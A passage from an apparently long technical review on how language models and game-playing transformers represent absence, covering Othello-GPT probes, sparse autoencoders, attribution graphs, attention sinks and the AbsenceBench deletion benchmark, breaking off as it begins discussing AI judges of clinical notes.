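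Late in the game, Othello-GPT may rely less on its representation of the full board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the model may be combining emptiness with simpler cues, such as whether the surrounding squares are occupied. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so any shortcut operates alongside that representation.

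### Neurons that need an empty square

To study how later neurons use the board, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a decision tree for each MLP neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

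Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal. One of the group's examples is "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", where the three squares lie on a diagonal. A player who moves to C0 would trap the disc on D1. If C0 is already occupied, a neuron that follows this rule should stay inactive even when the other two squares match. The neuron would then encode an absence by Hesse and colleagues' definition, because adding a disc to C0 lowers its activation.

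Singh and colleagues tested the rules by setting the neurons for one pattern to zero. They compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and in 0.76% with a different pattern. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions they seem to support, though in most cases the model could reach the same prediction in other ways.

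The labels on these neurons partly reflect a choice of wording. Some trees tested whether a square was "theirs" and then whether it was "empty", and the group rewrote two negative results as "mine". The two descriptions are equivalent because every square is exactly one of "mine", "theirs" or "empty". For the same reason, we can't tell from when a neuron fires whether it represents "empty" or "neither mine nor theirs".

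Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether illegal moves leave a trace in Othello-GPT's activations. They found that the model gives illegal moves little probability in total, though this rises to 7.1% by move 58. They then inserted illegal moves into the game and measured how far the residual stream shifted from one move to the next. Their detector flags a move if these shifts become unusually small after it. With 0.50 as chance, it scored about 0.76 for moves to empty squares that trap nothing, but only about 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. One possible reason is that naming an occupied square again doesn't change which squares are empty. Because the detector uses only the size of each shift, its low score for occupied squares isn't evidence that the model represents emptiness poorly.

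### One axis for emptiness and one for the players

A standard linear probe for this board has 192 vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these could be built from fewer parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, which they call a colour even when it is "empty". It also learns to turn the model's activation into a matrix B, and it scores each combination as

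score(square, colour) = r · B f

The probe was 99% accurate with 52 numbers per square and two per colour, although it had only 57.5% as many parameters as the standard probe. One number per colour wasn't enough. When the group plotted the three colour vectors, the axis with the greater spread separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the two players. Interventions based on these vectors, including ones that set a square to empty, led to almost no errors in the predicted moves.

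The probe's accuracy doesn't establish that Othello-GPT has one axis for emptiness that all squares share. Lee and colleagues also trained the probe on artificial activations in which each combination of square and colour had its own random vector, and it was again 99% accurate. Their evidence for shared structure comes from the square vectors. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, well above the share for the artificial activations. They say they aren't claiming that the model itself builds the board this way.

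### Why an "empty" vector isn't proof of an "empty" feature

Suppose the colour vectors are (−2, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for yours. The first number separates empty from occupied, and the second separates the players. Let z be the part of the activation that concerns one square, with B and r already applied, and suppose z = (1, 1). The score for each label is the dot product of z with its vector. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

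Now add (2, 0) to all three vectors. "Empty" becomes (0, 0), but the probabilities don't change:

| | Empty | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | (−2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Scores for z = (1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shifted vectors | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Scores for z = (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability in both cases | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

The shift adds the same amount, in this case 2, to every score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the original and shifted vectors define the same probe. Yet the original vectors seem to show a direction for emptiness, while the shifted ones seem to show a zero code, in which "empty" has no direction. Adding (−1, −1) instead would make "mine" the label with no direction.

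A three-way softmax probe therefore determines only two differences, such as "mine minus empty" and "yours minus empty". As Lee and colleagues point out, this is why two numbers per colour can be enough. The same would be true of any three labels in any model. Before comparing their probe with the standard one, they subtracted the average of the three vectors to remove the arbitrary part. The cosine of −0.862 between PLAYED and "empty" depends partly on this choice, because shifting the probe's vectors changes the direction of "empty".

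The order of the two axes is arbitrary too. Multiplying the second number in every colour vector by 3 gives empty (−2, 0), mine (1, 3) and yours (1, −3). If the probe also divides the second number in z by 3, every score stays the same, but the greatest spread is now between the players. So the plot doesn't show that the model separates empty from occupied more strongly than mine from yours.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the activations also encode the board in other directions. For each square, they removed the two difference directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. So at that layer, the model has no other linear record of which squares are empty.

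The test still can't rule out a separate feature for emptiness. Suppose the model had three independent features and represented empty as (1, 0, 0), mine as (0, 1, 0) and yours as (0, 0, 1). Deleting the two differences would turn all three into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and a new probe would fail in the same way.

### What the list of moves already gives away

A high probe score is impressive only if the answer is hard to predict from the input alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well simple classifiers can predict the board from summaries of the moves, made without working out which discs were flipped. The fullest summary records whether anyone has played on a square, who did and how long ago. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of probes on Othello-GPT. A classifier that always answered "empty" would score 0.46.

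| Source of the prediction | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Garg calls the best score from the summary the "floor". The linear probe for black, white and empty scores below it, so the placement of discs explains all of the probe's accuracy, and the result is no evidence that the model works out flips. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty scores 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, so their scores may understate what the activations contain.

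The baseline identifies empty squares perfectly, because the summary includes whether anyone has played on each square. Garg's figures fit a classifier that makes errors only about disc colour. It was right on 64% of occupied squares, and if it was right on every empty square (46% of the total), its overall accuracy would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81.

Probe scores therefore cannot show that Othello-GPT does more with empty squares than keep a record of the moves. Stronger evidence comes from the route through the first attention layer, which shows how the model gathers this record, and from the effect of erasing discs, which shows that the model uses it.

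### Blank squares in chess

In chess, a square can become empty again. Standard notation usually gives only the square a piece moves to, so "e4" shows that a pawn has arrived on e4 but not that it has left e2. A model therefore can't find the empty squares just by checking which ones appear in the list of moves.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer model on 16 million human chess games, read one character at a time. Linear probes classified each square as blank or as one of 12 piece types, six per player. For blank squares, the F1 score was 0.993 in the smaller model and 0.997 in the larger one. F1 combines the share of "blank" labels that are correct with the share of blank squares that the probe finds.

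Part of this score reflects how common blank squares are. Probes on untrained models also scored about 0.82 for blank squares, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces. If two-thirds of the squares were blank, a probe that always answered "blank" would have an F1 score of 0.80. The trained models clearly do better, but the raw score overstates the achievement.

Karvonen also removed pieces from the models' internal boards. He found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece and square from the residual stream, and sampled new moves. The share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

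After the intervention, the larger model treated the occupied square as available. It moved other pieces onto the square, which reduced the share of its moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%. This measure alone couldn't have shown that, because a model that had only stopped moving the piece would also do well on it. As a side effect, the intervention made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

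Karvonen also tried adding the "blank" vector while subtracting the piece vector. This worked, but subtracting the piece vector alone worked best. The model didn't need an extra signal for "blank" once the signal for the piece was gone, which fits a code where blank is the default. The evidence is only suggestive, because the probe's vectors have the same arbitrary offset as in Othello. Subtracting "my pawn" raises the score for "blank" relative to "my pawn" whichever code the model uses.

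Some later work assumes emptiness is a default. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how well sparse autoencoders recover the boards of chess and Othello models. Their list of board properties includes every piece on every square but not empty squares, and they don't score empty squares. Their method treats a square as empty if no feature for a piece is active, so the results can't show whether the autoencoders also learned features for emptiness.

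### A default that a move switches off

The evidence from Othello-GPT favours a code in which every square counts as empty by default until someone plays on it. Attention heads add a vector when a square has been played on, but nothing in the list of moves could trigger a matching vector for an unplayed square. When Nanda and colleagues replaced one move with another, the heads stopped adding evidence that the original move's square was occupied. Adding the "empty" vector to an occupied square restores the default.

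Of the four codes, the first attention layer's output uses the zero code for discs, because an unplayed square adds nothing to it. The neurons that Singh and colleagues describe then combine an empty square with the discs around it. They resemble the ReLU(c − p) neuron for a room without a window, where c is the surrounding discs and p is a disc on the square itself. Such a neuron is active only when the absence matters for a possible move.

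It is less clear whether the model also has a default-on feature for each empty square, separate from the neurons that detect legal moves. Nanda et al. and Lee et al. ran their main intervention tests on squares that held a disc. A more direct test would take an empty square where a move is legal and push the model's activations towards representing it as occupied, without favouring either player. If the model relies on a default-on feature, it should stop predicting a move there.

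Othello makes this kind of code easy to learn. The model needs to track only 60 squares, each with its own token, and each changes from empty to occupied at most once. The list of moves is complete, so any of these squares that doesn't appear in it is empty. Every prediction during training also depends on which squares are empty, so the model is constantly trained to track them.

Even here, the list omits passes, which players must make when they have no legal move. The model has to infer them from the board, and Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. The model is still nearly always right because the rules determine exactly when a player must pass. Ordinary prose has no such rules for what it leaves out. Novels rarely mention ceilings, for example, so a model that treated everything as absent until the text mentioned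 it would wrongly represent most rooms in novels as having no ceiling.

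## What sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams show when a feature is off

Researchers supplied the "empty" label for the Othello probes. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be missing from a page of prose, so researchers who study language models often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features without using labels. The SAE's design heavily affects how absence appears in those features.

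### Why feature strengths are never negative

The usual SAE works in four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant for each feature. This gives one number, u, per feature.
2. A sparsifying function turns most of these numbers into zero. The results are the feature strengths, z.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant vector b. The reconstruction is therefore z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.
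4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction as close as possible to x.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They let 40 features be active at each token, so about 99% were off.

Besides ReLU, sparse autoencoders commonly use JumpReLU, which sets everything below a positive threshold to zero, or TopK, which keeps only the k largest numbers. TopK also sets negative numbers to zero, but this rarely matters because the k largest are nearly always positive.

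Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the ban on negative strengths is separate from the pressure for sparsity. JumpReLU, for example, picks the z that minimises

½(z − u)² + λ (if z isn't zero), with z ≥ 0

Suppose λ is 0.5. If u is 2, keeping it adds 0.5 to the loss and dropping it adds ½ × 2² = 2, so it is kept. If u is 0.4, dropping it adds only 0.08, so it is dropped. If u is −2, dropping it again adds 2, but the condition z ≥ 0 rules out keeping it. Without that condition, −2 would be kept, as 2 is.

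### One axis, two features

Suppose a network uses a signed code for windows, with +2 for a window that is present and −2 for one that the text denies. An SAE without negative strengths needs two features for this axis, one pointing along d and the other along −d. With the threshold of 1 from the example above, the strengths are:

| Position on the axis | Feature along d | Feature along −d |
|---|---|---|
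| +2 | 2 | 0 |
| +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |

A weak hint of a window, a weak hint that there is none and no information at all look the same in the SAE's features. Its list of features would also include one for "window" and another for "no window", so a reader might conclude that the network has a separate absence feature. Comparing the two directions helps, because opposite ends of one axis have a cosine similarity of −1. But two separate directions can also give −1, depending on the constant b. If the network represents presence as (3, 0) and denial as (0, 3), which are perpendicular, and b is (1.5, 1.5), subtracting b leaves the SAE to reconstruct (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which are exact opposites.

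The constant b can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn an absence feature that the network doesn't have. Suppose a property has strength 3 at 90% of tokens and 0 at the rest. A feature for its presence would be active at 90% of tokens. If b includes the 3, a feature pointing in the opposite direction can give the same reconstruction while being active at only 10% of tokens, which is sparser.

Opposite pairs are common in real SAEs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features active on over 30% of tokens had a near-opposite partner. When they removed the directions of these frequent features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent features formed, so the directions come from the network rather than from SAE training. *How Optimality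 Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the pairs. In a simplified case, the best SAE uses one feature for a variable that is zero more than half the time and two opposite features for a variable that is usually nonzero.

The opposite of a feature needn't represent that feature's absence. Sun and colleagues examined a pair of opposite features. In one text, one seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

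### AbsTopK and its test results

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values. If the encoder produces (2.1, −3, 0.4, 1.2) and k is 2, TopK gives (2.1, 0, 0, 1.2) and AbsTopK gives (2.1, −3, 0, 0). AbsTopK turns the last feature off because −3 has a larger absolute value than 1.2. In either design, a zero may only mean that other features were stronger.

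Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at eight layers across four language models. In one test, they took a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then set selected SAE features to zero and measured how much of the accuracy lost to the bias came back. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK recovered 0.35 of the lost accuracy, TopK 0.26 and JumpReLU 0.28. AbsTopK was best at all eight layers. In a test of how well a few features predict properties such as topic or sentiment, it was best at six layers and worst at the other two.

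They also used the features to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. At the same layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on a safety benchmark from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 77.3% to 75.9%. With TopK, the safety score rose to 78.2 and accuracy fell to 75.2%. A direction computed from labelled examples did about as well as AbsTopK, with a slightly higher safety score in three of the four comparisons.

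Nelson and colleagues' later comparison on Pythia-160M is less favourable:

| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Similarity of feature directions between training runs | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap in which features are active between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Recovery from the biased data | 0.381 | 0.330 |

AbsTopK's greater stability is an important advantage, because two SAEs that disagree about which features are active can't both describe the model correctly. But AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately, although Zhu and colleagues had mostly found the opposite, and it also did worse on the bias test. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the reconstruction result. They also point out that the bias test sets features to zero, which more clearly means "absence" in a TopK SAE than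 in AbsTopK, where zero is the midpoint between a signed feature's two concepts.

Neither group measured whether people find signed features easier to understand. Zhu and colleagues' main example is a feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This example doesn't support their description of negative strengths as encoding negation, because a woman isn't the absence of a man. Their tests also don't compare a concept the text denies with one it doesn't mention.

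The two ends of a signed feature may be unrelated. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data in which pairs of features point in opposite directions and never occur together. A signed SAE can then cover each pair with one feature instead of two. This saving requires only that geometry, as with the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids selecting by absolute size for a similar reason, to keep each feature's meaning tied to a single direction.

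### A feature for the word "absent"

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, includes a GPT-2 small feature automatically labelled "phrases or sentences where something or someone is missing or lacking". When active, the feature makes the model more likely to produce "absent", "absence", "nonexistent", "lacking" and "missing". It is active on 0.012% of tokens.

In terms of the four codes, this is an ordinary feature for something present, the mention of absence. If the label is right, the feature should be active on both "the witness was absent" and "the signature was absent". A feature for a missing signature should be active on the second phrase but not the first, and also on a contract that ends with a blank signature line and never uses the word "absent". Adding the signature should turn off the missing-signature feature but not necessarily the feature for "absent", because a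 signed contract can still mention an absent witness.

### What attribution graphs leave out

SAE features show what is active but not what caused it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to trace the causes for a single prompt. They first train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of the model's MLP layers from their input. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The link from a source feature to a target has the value

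source's activation × weight from source to target

With the attention patterns held fixed, the links into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

Suppose feature T receives +4 from feature A and −2 from feature B. Its total is 2, so the graph shows T and both links. If B's contribution is −5 instead, the total is −1 and T is off. The graph then omits T, along with the links that would explain why it is off. An attribution graph can therefore show partial suppression of a feature but not complete suppression. It also omits inactive source features, because their activation is 0, which makes every link from them 0. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only from features with nonzero activation.

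Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity may be essential to a response. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, but there are many candidates, because the group's largest transcoder for this model has 30 million features and only about a hundred are active at each token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though inactive features are only one of several reasons for failure.

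Looking at the weights without any prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Many weights between features are just interference, and an obvious way to filter them out, keeping only pairs of features that are active together, can also remove the inhibitory links we need to find. If feature B always turns feature T off, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the link between them.

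### Searching for suppressed features

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts and looking at every feature that is active on at least one of them, much as Hesse and colleagues use images from other classes to expose inhibition. This works well when the researcher knows which contrast to make. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest deleting active features one at a time to see which inactive features turn on, which doesn't require a contrast. In the example, deleting B would raise T from −1 to 4, while a feature with no input at all would stay off.

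Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, try to separate these two kinds of inactivity with a score that combines how strongly the input drives a feature, how strongly active features suppress it and how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Across five models, they found that amplifying a feature's suppressors lowered its activation and changed the model's responses. However, they measure drive by the feature's total input, which already includes the suppression. T has a total input of −1, so it wouldn't count as suppressed by their definition. The search also begins with features that are more active on one set of prompts than on another, so it still requires contrasting sets of prompts.

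Another approach is to trace changes instead of activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injects a concept into a model and follows how the resulting change passes from feature to feature. In principle, a graph of these changes can include features that the injection turns down. Adding up effects can still hide suppression. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, combines a feature's effects over all positions in the image because the full graphs have around 10,000 nodes. It notes that a feature that raises a target in one place and lowers it equally in another can then appear to have no effect.

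*Hidden not Deleted* offers a setting where researchers know what a silent output conceals. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, with zero standing for absence. Further training adds a penalty on the output for one feature, B:

loss = average squared error over the 16 features + (output for B)²

The output that minimises this loss is 1/17 of B's true strength, so a B of 0.85 should produce an output of only 0.05. After this training, an output near zero no longer shows that B is absent. To check whether an intervention recovers B, the experiment includes inputs with B alone, with unrelated features and with nothing at all, because a method that reports B in the empty input isn't recovering it.

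### Choosing what to put in a feature's place

Many interventions ablate a feature, which means replacing its activation with a baseline value. Zero is the simplest baseline, but the network may not produce zero when the feature is absent.

Suppose the projection p on a "window" direction is 5 when the text mentions a window, 2 when it doesn't and −1 when it denies one. A later neuron computes ReLU(1 − p), so it is active for denials. A researcher runs the model on "The room had a window" and replaces p in several ways:

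| Replacement for p | New value | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 2.12 | 0 |
| Value from "The room had a low ceiling" | 2 | 0 |
| Value from "The room had no window" | −1 | 2 |

Setting p to zero partly activates the neuron for denials, but the model never uses zero for rooms whose windows aren't mentioned. The activation therefore doesn't show that removing "window" makes the model represent "no window".

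The mean avoids this problem here because most text doesn't mention windows. The mean is 2.12 if 5% of the sample mentions a window, 94% doesn't and 1% denies one. If half the sample mentioned a window and half didn't, the mean would be 3.5, which no sentence in the example produces.

The last two rows are counterfactual replacements, which take the value from another input. They give opposite results for the later neuron because one tests what happens when the text doesn't mention a window and the other tests what happens when the text says there is none. The researcher should replace only p, because copying the whole activation would bring in the low ceiling as well.

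Setting an SAE feature to zero is different from setting p to zero. If the SAE's constant b contributes 2 to p and the window feature contributes 3, turning the feature off leaves p at 2, the value for an unmentioned window. Sun and colleagues used this kind of baseline when they tested features linked to how uncertain a model's predictions are, setting the projection to the value given by the SAE's constant instead of to zero.

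Lindsey and colleagues went further and set features to a negative multiple of their original strength. In the example, changing the window feature from 3 to −3 would lower p to −1, the value for a denial. When they made the "Dallas" features negative in a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. The result shows that the model uses those features, but not how it would respond if they were merely inactive.

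## Missing text and attention that finds nothing

A transformer computes only at tokens, and a deleted sentence leaves none behind. To detect the deletion, the model has to compare the document with something else, such as an earlier version. Transformers compare pieces of text through attention, so what attention does when there is no match can affect whether the model detects the deletion.

### Weights that must add up to one

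An attention head computes three vectors for each token. The query represents what to look for, the key is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value is what the token passes on. To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, giving one score per token. Softmax, the function that turned the Othello probe's scores into probabilities, turns these scores into weights. The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights.

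Suppose a head looks for an earlier mention of a name, and the text so far has a first token and three words.

| Case | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Second word matches | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.993, 0.002 |
| Nothing matches | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Second word matches, first token scores 3 | 3, 0, 6, 0 | 0.047, 0.002, 0.948, 0.002 |
| Nothing matches, first token scores 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.870, 0.043, 0.043, 0.043 |

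In the second row the head has found nothing, but its weights still sum to one, so it outputs a blend of four irrelevant values. Lowering all four scores equally wouldn't help, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Four scores of −10 also give weights of 0.25.

### Attention sinks

The last two rows show how trained models avoid this. The first token gets a fairly high score whatever the query is, so it takes most of the weight unless a token that matches the query scores higher. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models also learn to give it a small value vector, so the weight it receives adds little to the output. In the last row, the three words share only 0.13 of the weight, and the head outputs almost nothing.

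Within the head, attention to the sink behaves like a default-on feature, because it is high until a match switches it off. But later layers receive the head's output, not its weights. If the sink's value is close to zero, "nothing found" reaches them as a zero code. They can't tell from this output whether the head searched for a name and failed or had no name to search for. (The near-zero output also lets researchers switch a head off by forcing its attention onto the sink.)

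*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) reviews several accounts of why sinks form. The most common is that a sink is a makeshift way for a head to do nothing, since softmax has no built-in way to do this. A related account is that doing nothing is useful because heads that always mixed information between tokens would gradually make the tokens' vectors too alike. Other work traces sinks to biases in the keys and finds that they strengthen as models grow. Some sinks also seem to broadcast information to the rest of the text, so a high weight on the first token doesn't prove that a head found nothing.

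The first account makes a testable prediction, which is that heads should stop using the sink if they have a better way to do nothing. One method adds a "phantom" key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero. The weight on token j becomes

exp(score of j) ÷ (exp(b) + sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

where b is a number that each head learns. With b = 3 and three words that score 0, the words' weights add up to 0.13, and the missing 0.87 contributes nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this design.

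Wang trained matched models with and without such mechanisms and found that sinks disappeared when the mechanism depended on the query, but remained when the model could only shrink each value according to that value's own content. This fits the account well, because whether a search has failed depends on the query. The phantom key improved prediction only slightly, lowering the loss by 0.0185 in models with 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 in models with 124 million, so ordinary sinks already seem to work fairly well.

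### Heads that respond to a missing token

Because the weights must sum to one, tokens compete for attention, and a head can use this competition to encode an absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) calls this an "absence rule" and gives an example from a first attention layer, in which one token activates an output feature unless "twitter" also appears. The word "twitter" draws attention away from the activating token, which suppresses the feature. In the third row of the table above, adding a distractor with a score of 8 would cut the matching word's weight from 0.948 to 0.12.

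This meets Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence. Like their dog-breed channels, the feature needs something else to activate it. According to the paper, distractors may be rare in ordinary text.

Other heads seem to check whether a token has appeared before. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified such heads in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small wrongly treated a new token as a repeat at most 4% of the time, even with 180 different tokens in the context. Transformers can therefore detect that a token is missing from the preceding text, at least when it is the token they are currently processing.

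### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., June 2025) tested whether language models could find deletions. Each model received an original document followed by a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens.

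The group scored the answers with F1, because a model could find every missing line by repeating the whole document. With 10% of lines missing, that strategy gets an F1 of only about 18%. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 87.3% on poetry and 95.4% on numbers but 30.9% on pull requests, where no model did better than 40.0%. Mixtral-8x7B scored 4.9% on poetry, far below what it would have scored by repeating every poem in full.

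Insertions were much easier to find than deletions. When the group added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on pull requests. This comparison isn't quite fair, since a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even without the original. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used less conspicuous insertions, such as invented legal clauses in contracts. The models it tested still found insertions more easily than deletions, so the odd content of the added lines doesn't explain the whole difference.

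These scores describe early-2025 models, which still held the top four places on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* in June 2026. Tong and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and described their performance on deletions as far below the maximum. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly didn't help Gemini. Today's strongest models may do much better, and any model that can run code can find every deletion with a short program that compares the two files.

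### Is a missing key the problem?

Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are hard because attention works by matching keys, and a gap has no key. To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. The table shows average F1 across the three kinds of document.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
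| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The group reports an average gain of 35.7% relative to the unmarked scores. The absolute gain is about 16 percentage points.

The result fits their explanation, but almost any explanation would predict it, because a marker does more than give attention something to match. It also shows how many lines are missing and where they were, which would help a human proofreader too. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 52.1% when every gap had a label, which suggests that much of its difficulty had other causes.

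The group also didn't observe attention directly, because they ran the models through online services that return text, not attention weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that scores on long-context benchmarks in general don't show where a model's attention went either.

Some of the other results fit the explanation less well:

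- Tong and colleagues inserted spaces inside words. On pull requests, a few extra spaces improved all three models' scores on deletions, although the gaps still had no keys. Part of the difficulty there probably comes from matching dense lines of code.
- Fu and colleagues found that models did worse on poetry and numbers when the instructions came after the documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poetry fell from 78.8% to 66.1%. The gaps were the same in both cases, so it matters whether the model knows what to compare while it reads.
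- Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. F1 may explain part of this. A model that finds every missing line but wrongly lists five others gets 95% if 50 lines are missing and 67% if five are.

The order of the documents suggests another explanation. A token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, and the original comes before the copy. When a model reads an inserted line in the copy, it can search the original, find no match and store that result at the inserted line's tokens. A deleted line appears only in the original, so its tokens can't store the result of a search through the copy. When the model writes its answer, it has to search for each original line in the copy alone, because a search of the whole prompt would find the line in the original.

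On this view, both tasks depend on a search that finds nothing, but only the insertion task has a convenient place to record the outcome. Putting the shortened copy first would test this, because each deleted line would then appear later as a line with no earlier match, just like an insertion. If deletions became about as easy to find as insertions, the difficulty would come more from the reading order than from the lack of a key.

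### Judging is easier than listing

Another explanation, which doesn't involve attention, is that models are worse at listing every item that fits a rule than at judging items one at a time. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed every word that fit. From the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 72-billion one, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The same models could write the rule as a program almost perfectly, so they had understood it.

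The words the models left out were in the prompt and had keys, so models omit items even when there is no gap in the text. AbsenceBench also asks for a list, which may account for some of its difficulty but can't account for all of it, because models list inserted lines almost perfectly. For GPT-5.1, reasoning also reduced the difference between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008.

Chen and colleagues also asked models to review answer keys that contained either a wrong extra item or an omission. With false alarms on correct keys subtracted, the models caught 30% of the extra items and 9% of the omissions, though the 9% wasn't clearly above zero. A reviewer can question an extra item because it is written down, but to notice an omission, the reviewer first has to think of the missing item, which whoever wrote the key failed to do.

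### AI judges that miss omissions in clinical notes

Missing text matters in medicine, where AI "scribes" turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. A second model, called a judge, often checks the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the error was an omission, such as a missing drug allergy, and in 202 it was something added or altered.

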